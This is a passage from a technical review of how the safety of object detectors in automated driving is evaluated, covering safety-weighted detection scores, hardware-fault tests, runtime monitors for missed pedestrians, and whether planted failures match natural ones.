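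where pₜ(x) is the probability of position x at time t with the true objects, and qₜ(x) is the probability with the detected ones. If the two plans are identical, PKL is 0, and there is no upper limit.

In a simplified example, the car can be in one of two positions at a single future moment, in front of a zebra crossing or on it. With the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping in front and 10% to driving on. If the detected objects change this to 50% each, PKL is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. If they reverse it to 10% and 90%, PKL is 1.76.

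The score weights a missed pedestrian by how much detecting her would have changed the plan, so no one has to decide in advance which objects are dangerous. But this makes the score depend on the planner. If the planner responds too little to pedestrians, a detector that misses them can get a good score.

### Planted errors in recorded traffic

Rønnestad and colleagues tested both scores by editing detector output for nuScenes, which contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore. They considered only cars, because PKL gives one value for a whole scene while OCM treats each class separately. They ran a ready-made lidar detector called SSN, discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.40, and combined the two OCM measures into a single score:

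OCM score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

using the weighted versions of both.

They drew 1,000 frames at random for each of three data sets. They left the first set unaltered. In the second, they added up to three false cars per frame with a confidence of 0.99, each at most 5 metres to the side and between 10 metres behind and 30 metres ahead. In the third, they deleted up to three correctly detected cars per frame within a radius drawn at random between 10 and 40 metres. They then dropped frames with no cars or nothing to delete, which left 894, 923 and 739 frames respectively.

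They also dropped frames with a PKL of exactly 0 because they wanted to plot its logarithm. This could make PKL look more sensitive than it is. If deleting a car doesn't change the plan at all, PKL stays at 0 and has failed to react to the planted error, but that frame is left out of the results.

Both scores were much worse in the edited sets. In another experiment, Rønnestad and colleagues planted one to five errors in each of 100 frames, and the average of each score worsened as the number of errors rose. PKL reacted more strongly to false cars and the OCM score to missing ones. The OCM score fell steeply with the first few errors and then levelled off, while PKL kept getting worse at a roughly steady rate. A developer can also use the OCM's two components to tell the types of error apart, since false cars leave safety-weighted recall unchanged, but can't do so from PKL alone.

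The table shows how well the two scores agreed on which frames were good, measured by rank correlation. The number of frames is in brackets.

| Data set | All frames | At most 8 cars | At most 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.32 (894) | 0.37 (447) | 0.41 (224) |
| Cars deleted | 0.33 (739) | 0.50 (305) | 0.60 (114) |
| False cars added | 0.25 (923) | 0.27 (476) | 0.20 (250) |

The two scores don't agree closely with each other, as they would if both tracked danger closely. At least one must track danger poorly in many frames, but we can't tell which from the correlations. Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both are indicators of safety and that developers should use them together.

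### One junction, scored both ways

The scores can diverge widely on a single frame. In one, the car is turning right at a junction while two other cars cross in front of it from the right. Rønnestad and colleagues scored two lidar detectors, SSN and PointPillars, on this frame, then added a false car close to the turning car. In a separate run, they deleted the nearest real car, which was just off the turning car's front left corner. A high OCM score and a low PKL are both good.

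| | OCM score, SSN | PKL, SSN | OCM score, PointPillars | PKL, PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.955 | 3.67 | 0.693 | 0.68 |
| False car added | 0.845 | 5.17 | 0.633 | 20.74 |
| Nearest car deleted | 0.799 | 3.31 | 0.556 | 4.50 |

Deleting the nearest car lowered SSN's OCM score from 0.955 to 0.799, but its PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31. (The two components printed for the lower OCM score, 0.880 and 0.720, actually give 0.792.)

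The drop in the OCM score follows from the formula. Deleting the car, which had a weight of 1, lowered safety-weighted recall from 0.998 to 0.720, so the car must have made up about 28% of the total weight in the scene. Deleting a correctly detected car cannot raise safety-weighted recall, whether or not the car matters for the manoeuvre.

PKL can improve when a car is deleted because it compares complete plans. SSN's output had already shifted the plan before the deletion, and errors can offset each other. For example, a misplaced box may make the plan too cautious and a missing car may make it less cautious, so the two errors together bring it closer to the right plan. Rønnestad and colleagues confirm that the plan moved closer to the one based on the true objects, but they don't trace which other errors were involved.

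Errors can also reinforce each other. PointPillars falsely detected two cars almost directly in front of the vehicle, yet its PKL was a nearly perfect 0.68. A third false detection raised it to 20.74, probably because the three together forced a different route.

PKL is therefore hard to use for judging a single correction. Suppose SSN missed the nearest car and an engineer fixed this. PKL would worsen from 3.31 to 3.67, and the engineer might conclude that the fix had made the detector less safe. An average over many frames should be less affected by such coincidences, but a safety engineer often cares about a single frame.

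### Weights based on distance, errors planted by distance

The OCM's formula gives nearby cars a high weight, and the experimenters deleted nearby cars in this trial, so the score had to fall. The fall confirms that the program calculates the formula correctly. The trial can't test the assumption that nearby cars are the dangerous ones, because the score and the planted errors are both based on it.

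The PKL results partly answer this, because PKL has no weight for distance and also got worse on average when cars close to the vehicle were deleted. Many of the deleted cars therefore affected where the vehicle would go, at least for that planner. But a changed plan isn't necessarily dangerous, and the evidence is weaker still because frames with a PKL of 0 were removed.

The trial also lacks a control group of harmless errors. Deleting any correctly detected car lowers ordinary recall too, so a drop in the safety-weighted score doesn't show that the score reacts to danger in particular. To show that, the experimenters would also have to delete cars that don't affect safety and check that the score barely changes.

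Such a test would need objects whose distance does not match their danger, such as a harmless parked car 5 metres away behind a crash barrier, or a motorcycle 60 metres away on a collision course. The OCM would probably do badly on the parked car, because its weights take no account of barriers or lanes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi show a scene in which κ_r is close to 1 for a line of cars that will pass close on the right without a collision.

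### Flipped bits and misleading averages

Tests with simulated hardware faults reveal a different problem with AP. Radiation or an electrical leak can flip a bit in a computer's memory and change one of the millions of numbers in a neural network. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated 50,000 such flips in three object detectors, either in the stored weights or in the intermediate values calculated for each image. They used 1,000 images from each of several collections.

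Flips in the weights of the detector YOLOv3 altered its results on only about 3% of the KITTI road-scene images but reduced AP from 89.4% to 34.4%, a drop that suggests far more widespread failure. The affected images contained an average of 59 additional false boxes, nearly all with a confidence close to 1.

AP exaggerates the damage because it counts the most confident boxes first. Suppose a detector finds all 100 people in a set of images and also reports 100 false boxes, all in one image. AP stays at 100% if the false boxes have the lowest confidence, because they are counted after recall has reached 100%, but it falls to 31% if they have the highest confidence and are counted first. A car would face the same 100 false detections in either case.

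In another detector, Faster R-CNN, flips in intermediate values changed AP by less than 0.1%, although the 0.7% of images affected lost a third of their correct detections on average. Across all the images, that is a loss of roughly 0.2% of detections. AP is a fair summary of the total loss here, but it can't distinguish a few misses scattered across many images from the loss of a third of the detections in a single image.

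Qutub and colleagues instead propose IVMOD, the share of images in which a fault silently changes the number of missed objects or false boxes. It ranged from 0.4% to 4.2%. They advise using IVMOD only with measures of severity, such as the share of the image that false boxes cover, because an image counts the same whether the fault hides one distant pedestrian or everyone in the road. IVMOD corrects the way AP combines errors from different images, but it does not identify which errors are dangerous.

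How long an error lasts also matters, because a vehicle's tracking software can often discard an object that appears in a single frame. Qutub and colleagues planted lasting faults, in which a bit stays stuck at 1, while YOLOv3 processed a video of 126 frames. They counted a false object as persistent if it covered the same area in at least 10 of 15 frames, which is about half a second. They estimated that 3% of random weight faults would cause persistent false objects, and that nearly all of these objects would cover more than 15% of the picture. A score that treats each frame separately gives the same result for ten false boxes in a row as for ten scattered through the video.

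### Scores that include injury

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes the likely harm of a collision in the score. The preprint is from December 2025, but the score first appeared at a conference in 2020. If a detector misses an object within a safety distance, the program estimates the speed of a possible impact and multiplies the score by 0.9 if the impact would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones and 0 if it would probably be fatal.

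Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in a recorded KITTI scene to create a possible collision. A detector found five of the nine objects and reported no false boxes, so recall was 56% and precision 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist in the car's way, which reduced the safety score to 0. The example shows how the score works, but the researchers chose both the danger and the penalty for it.

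EPSM, a newer score from the same group at the University of Tübingen, also covers lane detection. In *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), the weight of a missed object is its criticality times the severity of a collision. For a vehicle on a collision course, the criticality is

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5))),

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Severity comes from accident statistics and depends on the impact speed and, for pedestrians, on age. The worst miss in a frame counts 16 times and the next worst 4 times, so that many harmless detections can't outweigh one dangerous miss.

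Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 scenarios in which two vehicles collide, taken from DeepAccident, a collection of traffic scenes with and without accidents. They used a statistical model in place of a real detector, which let them control what it missed. In one scenario, it failed to report a car approaching from the left. As the car came closer, EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines ordinary precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

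The contrast is a convincing argument against F1. But as a test of EPSM, it has the same weakness as the nuScenes trial, because a score calculated from time to collision must fall as a missed car approaches on a collision course. The collision is also part of the recorded scenario and happens whatever the simulated detector reports, so the scenarios can't show which misses would cause a crash.

For pedestrians, EPSM sets the criticality to 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres. The radius does not depend on the car's speed, although a car at 50 km/h covers 6 metres in less than half a second. Every test scenario was a collision between two vehicles, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the rule for pedestrians works.

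The verbal rating for a score depends on the scale. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 means "good, low probability of minor injuries" on the older scale from Volk and colleagues, but "bad, low probability of minor injuries" on EPSM's. The average combined score in the DeepAccident test was 0.55, which would be good on the older scale and bad on EPSM's. No outcome data supports an acceptance threshold based on these ratings.

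### Correlation with collisions

A stronger test compares each detector's scores with what happens when a vehicle drives using it. In a closed-loop simulation, the detector's output affects steering and braking, which affect what the sensors record next. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next, the simulation shows whether the car can still stop.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report such a comparison from their own earlier work. Their score, USC, is based on the fact that it is usually more dangerous to place an obstacle too far away than too close. It multiplies two values. One is the share of the true object's area in the camera view that the predicted box covers. The other compares distances at the nearest point and the two visible outer corners:

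distance ratio = [min(1, g₁/p₁) × min(1, g₂/p₂) × min(1, g₃/p₃)]^(1/3),

where g is the true distance of a point and p the predicted one. (The paper prints "max", but only "min" gives the upper limit of 1 that it describes.) If all three points of a truck are 10 metres away and the detector places them at 12.5 metres, the ratio is 0.8. If it places them at 8 metres, the ratio is 1, although ordinary IoU would penalise both errors.

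USC applies only to objects that the detector has found. To include misses and false boxes, Liao and colleagues average it with NDS, the standard nuScenes detection score. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the collision rate in the simulation:

| Score | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.81 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.81 |
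| Average of NDS and USC | 0.93 |

This is better evidence than a reaction to deleted boxes, since the collision rate doesn't come from the score's own formula. But ordinary average precision also does fairly well, because a detector that is better overall tends to cause fewer collisions. USC alone was hardly better than NDS.

The combined score's lead may also be uncertain, because such comparisons usually cover few detectors. With nine detectors, for example, the 95% interval would be about 0.68 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.93, and 0.07 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.70. USC's developers also ran the comparison themselves, so an independent replication with other detectors and another planner would be valuable.

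Liao and colleagues also used a related idea to train SparseDrive, a complete driving system that plans a path from camera images. They added EC-IoU, a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car. Each row of the table is an average over ten training runs.

| Training | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4% | 42.5% | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, moderate weighting | 51.7% | 43.2% | 0.086% |
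| With EC-IoU, strong weighting | 51.5% | 43.3% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30% while the standard score, NDS, got slightly worse, so a developer who relied on NDS would have chosen the version with the most collisions. But these collision rates come from planned paths in recorded nuScenes scenes, where the traffic can't respond to the car and the car never faces the later consequences of its plan. The new training may also have changed the planner directly, since the planner is trained together with the rest of the system.

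Turning such correlations into accident forecasts would be a mistake. Liao and colleagues do this for a junction where self-driving cars have already halved collisions to 5.48 per year. They assume a correlation of −0.8 and calculate that additional roadside sensors, which raise the detection score by 7.5 points, would prevent another 2.81 collisions per year. Under the same formula, the same improvement would bring a junction with 1.44 collisions per year to zero, and any larger improvement would give a negative number. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Even a correlation of −0.8 across detectors wouldn't establish that raising one detector's score prevents collisions in the same proportion.

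### What should count as a dangerous error?

Each of these trials needs a reference standard for identifying dangerous errors independently of the score. Experimenters who delete boxes know which ones are missing but not which deletions are dangerous, and the nuScenes trial had to use closeness as a proxy for danger.

Human judgement could supply part of what is missing, and Rønnestad and colleagues suggest it for future work. An experienced driver would recognise that a parked car behind a barrier is harmless. But drivers may also judge by closeness, as the formulas do, and they can't easily predict how a particular planner will react to a missing box. Researchers would also have to check how well the drivers agree, since the students in Johnson and colleagues' experiment often described the same slice differently.

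Collisions in closed-loop simulation are the closest of the three to what a safety case needs to show, but they depend on the planner and the realism of the simulated traffic. With a good detector, they may also be so rare that researchers need a very large number of runs. Planting errors in the simulation would reduce that number. Researchers could run each scenario twice with identical traffic, once with the complete detector output and once with one pedestrian removed from that output for a chosen number of frames. If only the second run ends in a collision, the missed detection was dangerous for this vehicle in this situation.

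Suppose they do this for 200 misses, of which 40 cause a collision and 160 do not. The safety-weighted score crosses a preset alarm threshold for 34 of the dangerous misses and 24 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 85% and its false alarm rate is 15%. If every scenario contains the same number of pedestrians and the detector finds all the others, ordinary recall falls by the same amount for each miss, so it would flag either all 200 misses or none.

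The harmless group should include pedestrians close to the car, and the dangerous group should include some who are far away when the detector first misses them. Otherwise a score based only on distance could pass the test. The experimenters would also have to repeat the test whenever the planner or the permitted speed changes, because a miss that leaves enough room to brake at 30 km/h may cause a collision at 50 km/h.

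## Do runtime monitors raise the alarm when a person is missed?

A safety-weighted score requires the true position of every pedestrian. A car on the road doesn't have those positions, so a runtime monitor has to work without them. For each frame, the monitor calculates a number from the camera image, the detector's internal values or the bounding boxes it outputs, and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold. The car can then slow down or switch to a fallback system.

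For road safety, a runtime monitor should raise the alarm when the detector misses a person. Many published tests measure something else, such as whether the monitor recognises images unlike the training data or catches errors of any kind.

### Unfamiliar images, wrong answers and missed people

Suppose a dust storm turns a street orange, unlike anything in the training images, but the detector still finds all four pedestrians. A monitor for unfamiliar images raises an alarm, which is correct by the monitor's definition but doesn't help the car. The next day, in ordinary sunshine, the detector misses a child next to a parked van, and the monitor raises no alarm because the image resembles thousands of training images. Later, the detector finds everyone on the pavement but also mistakes a picture on an advertising poster for a person, so its output is wrong even though it hasn't missed anyone.

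Out-of-distribution detection is the search for unfamiliar input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that it is only a substitute for the real task, which is to catch the network's errors. In their example, a classifier of small photographs recognises a cat in a heavily overexposed picture, even though such input is unfamiliar, and misclassifies a frog in a familiar, unaltered one.

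It is also unclear when an image counts as "unfamiliar". In the same example, a brightness factor of 2 cuts the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so most of its answers are still right. The label does not depend on the network under test. If a developer replaced the classifier with a much worse one, a monitor that flagged exactly the unfamiliar images would still get a perfect score.

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on two types of network and 27 sets of altered or unrelated images. They concluded that good results on unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and don't show which monitor catches errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) accordingly defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

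### Why confidence is little help

A monitor might still detect the missed child from a discarded low-confidence box, but it has no confidence value to check if the detector produced no box for the child.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether low detection confidence warns of missed road users, using a lidar detector and the nuScenes recordings. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. They scored each monitor by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random error frame a higher alarm value than a random error-free frame. A monitor that treated a low maximum confidence in the frame as a warning scored 0.436, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The likely reason is that detectors tend to miss someone in crowded scenes, where at least one other object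 usually gets a high confidence.

### Distance and uncertainty

A monitor can instead measure how far the network's internal values are from those for the training images. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes one that records which units in a layer are on or off for each training image, and warns if a new image produces a pattern that isn't on record. In a network that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, it flagged a few images that the network had classified with at least 92% confidence. The network may still have classified them correctly, since a new pattern suggests only that the image is unfamiliar. In the lidar test, a monitor that used the distance to the 50 most similar error-free training frames reached an AUROC of 0.617.

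Another approach is to measure the detector's uncertainty. The developer trains several copies of the detector, or runs one copy several times with different units switched off at random, and compares the results. If a pedestrian's box appears in only six of ten runs, the disagreement indicates uncertainty. But when all ten runs miss her, they agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists both variants among the established methods but tests neither.

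### Detectors that fail together

Copies of one detector are likely to share its blind spots, so a developer might prefer to compare detectors of different designs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures how often such detectors make the same errors in 2,000 images from the CARLA simulator. The measure is the number of errors common to all detectors divided by the total number of real objects and false boxes, calculated for each image and then averaged.

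| Number of detectors | Errors common to all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% |

The improvement is much smaller than it would be if the detectors failed independently. At least one of the five was wrong in 37.2% of cases, so none of them can have a higher error rate than that. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together in at most 0.372⁵ = 0.7% of cases.

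The choice of detectors matters more than their number. Three versions of YOLO shared 13.1% of errors, while two detectors of different designs, FCOS and SSD, shared only 7.1%. Adding cameras helped less than adding detectors of a different design. One network with five cameras, mounted up to 60 cm either side of the centre, still shared 9.7% of errors across all views, about the same share as two different networks with one camera.

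A monitor could raise an alarm whenever two detectors disagree. YOLOv8n was wrong in 19.4% of cases, and a second detector, RT-DETR, shared its error in 9.6% of all cases. The monitor would therefore detect only about half of YOLOv8n's errors, and it would also raise an alarm for every error that RT-DETR made alone. These figures combine misses and false boxes for all kinds of objects. The monitor could do worse on missed people, because two detectors are more likely to miss the same half-hidden pedestrian than to invent the same false one.

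### Networks trained to predict misses

A developer can also run the detector on labelled images, note where it misses someone, and train a second network to predict these misses. Yatbaz and colleagues did this with 22,507 lidar frames. Their monitor, TRIM, calculates five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each of several hundred sets of internal values, and tracks them over four frames, or 1.5 seconds.

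TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.686 for a single-frame version. It had to flag 50% of the error-free frames to catch 80% of the error frames, and 76% to catch 95%. Even these results may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers compared seven combinations of network layers on the test frames and highlighted the best. They recommend using the signal alongside other evidence rather than as a standalone alarm.

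*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports far better results for a monitor that predicts when the detector YOLOv8 misses people in photographs. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal values with those of DINO, a large network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. The idea is that the two should match when YOLOv8 interprets the scene correctly.

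The monitor takes YOLOv8's values at three scales, for small, medium and large objects, and 768 numbers with which DINO summarises the whole picture. One trained network turns the YOLOv8 values into a list of 64 numbers, using DINO's summary as additional input. Another turns the summary itself into a second list of 64. The monitor then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

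s = a · b / (|a| × |b|).

The monitor accepts the image if s is above 0.843 and raises an alarm otherwise. Two random lists of this length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so s is close to 0. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm if either network produces nonsense.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor on about 58,000 COCO photographs of people. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and safe otherwise. They set the threshold on about 6,400 other images so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe ones. YOLOv8 had already trained on these images, so the false alarm rate on new photographs may not be exactly 5%.

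The monitor was compared with GRAM, KNN and ViM, three methods that flag unusual internal values in YOLOv8 and were given only safe images. A fourth method learned from the same safe and unsafe labels as the monitor but used only DINO's summary. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The unfamiliar images include cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather.

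| Monitor | Ordinary COCO images | Average over six unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Trained on DINO's summary alone | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Knowledge-guided failure prediction | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary images, the three methods that look for unusual values were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54, against 0.93 for the new monitor. On unfamiliar images, the new monitor's lead was small, and KNN beat it on handmade objects, as did both KNN and ViM on sketches. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor achieves 85% on novel images too, but their results show 34.2%.

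The large lead on ordinary images is partly due to the labels, which the three weaker methods lacked. A simpler network with the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7%, so the angle adds less than a percentage point. No network in the comparison was trained on the labels with YOLOv8's values alone, so it is hard to tell how much DINO contributes.

Recall in accepted images also differs from sensitivity. If a test set has 100 photographs of one person each and 10 of crowds of 20, a detector that finds 90 of the single people and half of each crowd has a recall of 190 / 300 = 63%. A monitor that rejects the crowds raises the recall in accepted images to 90%, but it flags only 10 of the 20 images with a missed person, so its sensitivity is 50%. The COCO test images contain four people on average, and the more people an image contains, the more likely the detector is to miss one.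 Comparing the monitor with one that only counts boxes would show how much of the result comes from recognising crowds.

### Planted corruptions change the ranking

Zimmermann and colleagues used natural misses, as did Yatbaz and colleagues. Dario and colleagues tried the same monitors on both natural errors and planted corruptions, but their detector finds runways for landing aircraft rather than people. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box inaccurately or added a false one.

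The input monitor measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any is outside its usual range in the training images. The model monitor checks whether the network's internal values for each reported box resemble those for correct detections. The table shows the results converted to sensitivity and false alarm rate.

| Test images | Images with an error | Input monitor | Model monitor |
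|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% / almost 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Brightness, strong | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |

On unaltered images, each monitor caught a fifth of the errors, but the model monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the input monitor. On corrupted images, the input monitor caught more errors in 14 of 15 settings. A developer who tested only on corrupted images and counted the errors caught would choose the input monitor, although its alarms on unaltered images were hardly better than chance.

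The input monitor did well on corrupted images mainly by rejecting nearly all of them. That may be reasonable after a camera fault, since the strongest noise caused errors in 82% of images. But among images with the same corruption, the monitor could barely distinguish those the detector handled correctly from those it didn't.

The model monitor has a different problem. It checks the values behind each reported box, so a missed runway may leave it with nothing to check. This could explain why it caught only 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. (How well planted image changes represent natural ones is a separate question.)

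### Trouble reproducing the results

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce published results for two classifier monitors, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and applied a third tool, Prophecy, to the same task. All the errors were natural misclassifications.

SelfChecker raises an alarm if most of the network's selected layers point to a different category from the final answer. The team reproduced its results on the one network its developers had supplied, which sorts tiny photographs into ten categories. SelfChecker caught 64% of the errors there, with a false alarm rate of 3%. DeepInfer derives conditions that the input should meet. The team's results for DeepInfer matched the published ones on only two of four tabular datasets. Neither tool ran on the other's type of data without changes to the code.

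Part of the confusion came from the word "positive", which meant a wrong prediction for SelfChecker but usually means a correct one elsewhere. The comparison seems to contain a similar mix-up. Its counts for DeepInfer on the photographs imply 4,401 wrong predictions, but the classifier made only 1,955. The numbers add up if the counts of correct and false alarms were swapped, and the same is true of all 29 networks for tabular data. If so, DeepInfer caught 76% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 49%, instead of the published 89% and 27%. The finding that DeepInfer performed best on average is therefore doubtful.

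### 100,000 frames

Suppose a car records 100,000 frames, and the detector misses a person in 0.5% of them. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Person missed | Nobody missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 400 | 4,975 |
| **Silence** | 100 | 94,525 |

Because misses are rare, only 400 of the 5,375 alarms, or 7%, are correct. At ten frames per second, the drive lasts just under three hours, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4%. TRIM's false alarm rate of 50% at the same sensitivity would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

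Braking hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind the car, so the car could wait for three alarms in a row before braking. If frames were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate to 0.05³ = 0.0125%, or about 12 frames in the whole drive, and the sensitivity to 0.8³ = 51%. The true false alarm rate would be higher, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and whatever causes a false alarm in one will often cause it in the next. Waiting would also delay the car's reaction.

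TRIM can predict errors up to 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detects current ones, which might make up for the delay. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that these predictions may do well partly because errors persist, in which case the monitor is detecting a miss that has already begun.

More false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder. The car could slow down a little, briefly accept boxes with lower confidence, or give more weight to its radar. It would have to do this for the whole scene, since neither TRIM nor knowledge-guided failure prediction indicates where the missed person is. Zimmermann and colleagues also suggest asking a human operator. The monitor may seem unnecessary where people already watch the cameras. Sahu and colleagues left their monitor out of a pedestrian detector for road tunnels because the tunnel's operators cross-check the results.

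The alarms can also help after the drive. If annotators check the 5,375 flagged frames, they will find 400 misses, while the same number of randomly chosen frames would contain about 27. The developer can use the 400 for training or look for a weak slice among them. This collection leaves out the 100 misses that raised no alarm, so it will underrepresent the kinds of misses the monitor tends not to flag.

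## Do results on planted failures hold for natural ones?

In Dario and colleagues' runway trial, different monitors did best on planted corruptions and on natural errors. This conflicts with the assumption behind testing assurance measures on planted failures, which is that a measure that finds planted failures will also find natural ones.

How closely results on planted failures must match results on natural ones depends on what the results are used for. A safety case that cites a sensitivity of 85% from the umbrella trial is sound only if the measure finds natural gaps at about the same rate. A developer choosing between two search tools only needs the one that does better on planted failures to do better on natural ones too.

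The advantage of planting failures is that experimenters know what is wrong with each detector, can build matching detectors without the failure, and can repeat the whole procedure 20 times. A natural failure usually comes in a single detector, which has an unknown number of other weaknesses and no matching detector to compare it with. A bad result on planted failures is also informative without much further argument, because there is little reason to expect a search that misses a planted 45-point gap to find a subtle one.

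A good result is harder to interpret, because planted failures tend to be strong and to have a single cause. Suppose a search finds 90% of 45-point gaps and 30% of 15-point gaps. A trial that plants only 45-point gaps gives a sensitivity of 90%. If four out of five natural gaps are 15 points and the rest are 45, the sensitivity to natural gaps is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The planted failure may also be one the measure was designed to detect. For example, Konforti and colleagues tinted digits red and put "red" on their tool's list of concepts.

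Planted failures may also be harder to detect than natural ones. Andrews (2005) compared artificial and real faults in ordinary programs and concluded that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect. A trial with hand-seeded faults could therefore make a good test method look worse than it is.

### Mutants and real faults in ordinary software

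Software engineers have examined this assumption more thoroughly than anyone else. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected faults that the developers of five Java programs had found and fixed. They began with 1,179 changes marked as bug fixes, kept those where a test failed before the fix and passed after it, and removed every unrelated edit by hand. That left 357 faults, each with two versions of the program that differed only in the fix.

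For each fault, they then built pairs of test suites that differed only in one test, which exposes the fault. If adding this test also kills more mutants, the fault is coupled to those mutants, and a developer trying to kill them might have written the test earlier. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the extra test covered no additional code, so broader coverage could not explain any extra kills.

Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants. Coupling another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutants, and Just and colleagues regard the remaining 17% as beyond the method.

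*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. A test method could therefore detect most of the mutants in a trial without detecting many that behave like a real fault.

### Mutants and real faults in neural networks

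Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) extended the question to neural networks in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. They used 86 documented faults to compare mutants that DeepCrime made before training with mutants that DeepMutation++ made from the trained network.

They calculated two values for each mutant, overlap and coupling. Overlap is the realism score described earlier, which was 0.375 in the three-image example. Coupling is the chance that an image that kills the mutant also exposes the real fault. In the same example, the mutant's total is 1.2 and the amount it shares with the fault is 0.6, so coupling is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

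| Mutants made | Median coupling, by type of mutant | Median overlap, by type of mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Mostly above 0.50, at most about 0.60 | About 0.15 to 0.25 |
| After training | At most about 0.50 | Below 0.20 |

Mutants made before training had or tied for the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults. This supports planting failures in the training data or program rather than in the finished weights, even though retraining can take 60 to 150 times as long.

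A coupling of 0.5 can occur even when a mutant is unrelated to the real fault. If the fault makes the network fail on half of all test images, about half of the images that kill any unrelated mutant will also expose the fault, and coupling does not correct for this. Overlap is the stricter measure, and it is low for both kinds of mutant.

The mutants matched faults in the training data least well. The 19 data faults were missing values, outliers, duplicates and inconsistent entries, and the mutants' overlap with them stayed below 0.4. This is a reason for caution about detector trials, which often plant the failure in the training data. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these faults was a missing subgroup, such as people with umbrellas, and the networks had at most 29 layers.

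Choosing more realistic mutants in advance helps only a little. When Ahmed and Makedonski kept only the settings that had often scored well on both realism and difficulty, the share of mutants for new faults that scored above the median on both rose from 22% to 27%.

The real faults in such studies are also a selected sample. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. Faults that depend on private data or a particular camera are likely to be left out.

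### Artificial and real bad weather

Engineers can easily add fog or noise to a picture, and Hüger's chain of evidence for KI Absicherung depends on networks that are robust to such corruptions also being robust to natural changes.

In 2020 the answer for image classifiers was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks trained to recognise the contents of photographs. They first removed the effect of general quality, because a more accurate network usually does better on any set of pictures. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard network's accuracy on new pictures from its accuracy on the ordinary test set, and defined effective robustness as

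ρ = (accuracy on the new pictures) − β(accuracy on the ordinary test set).

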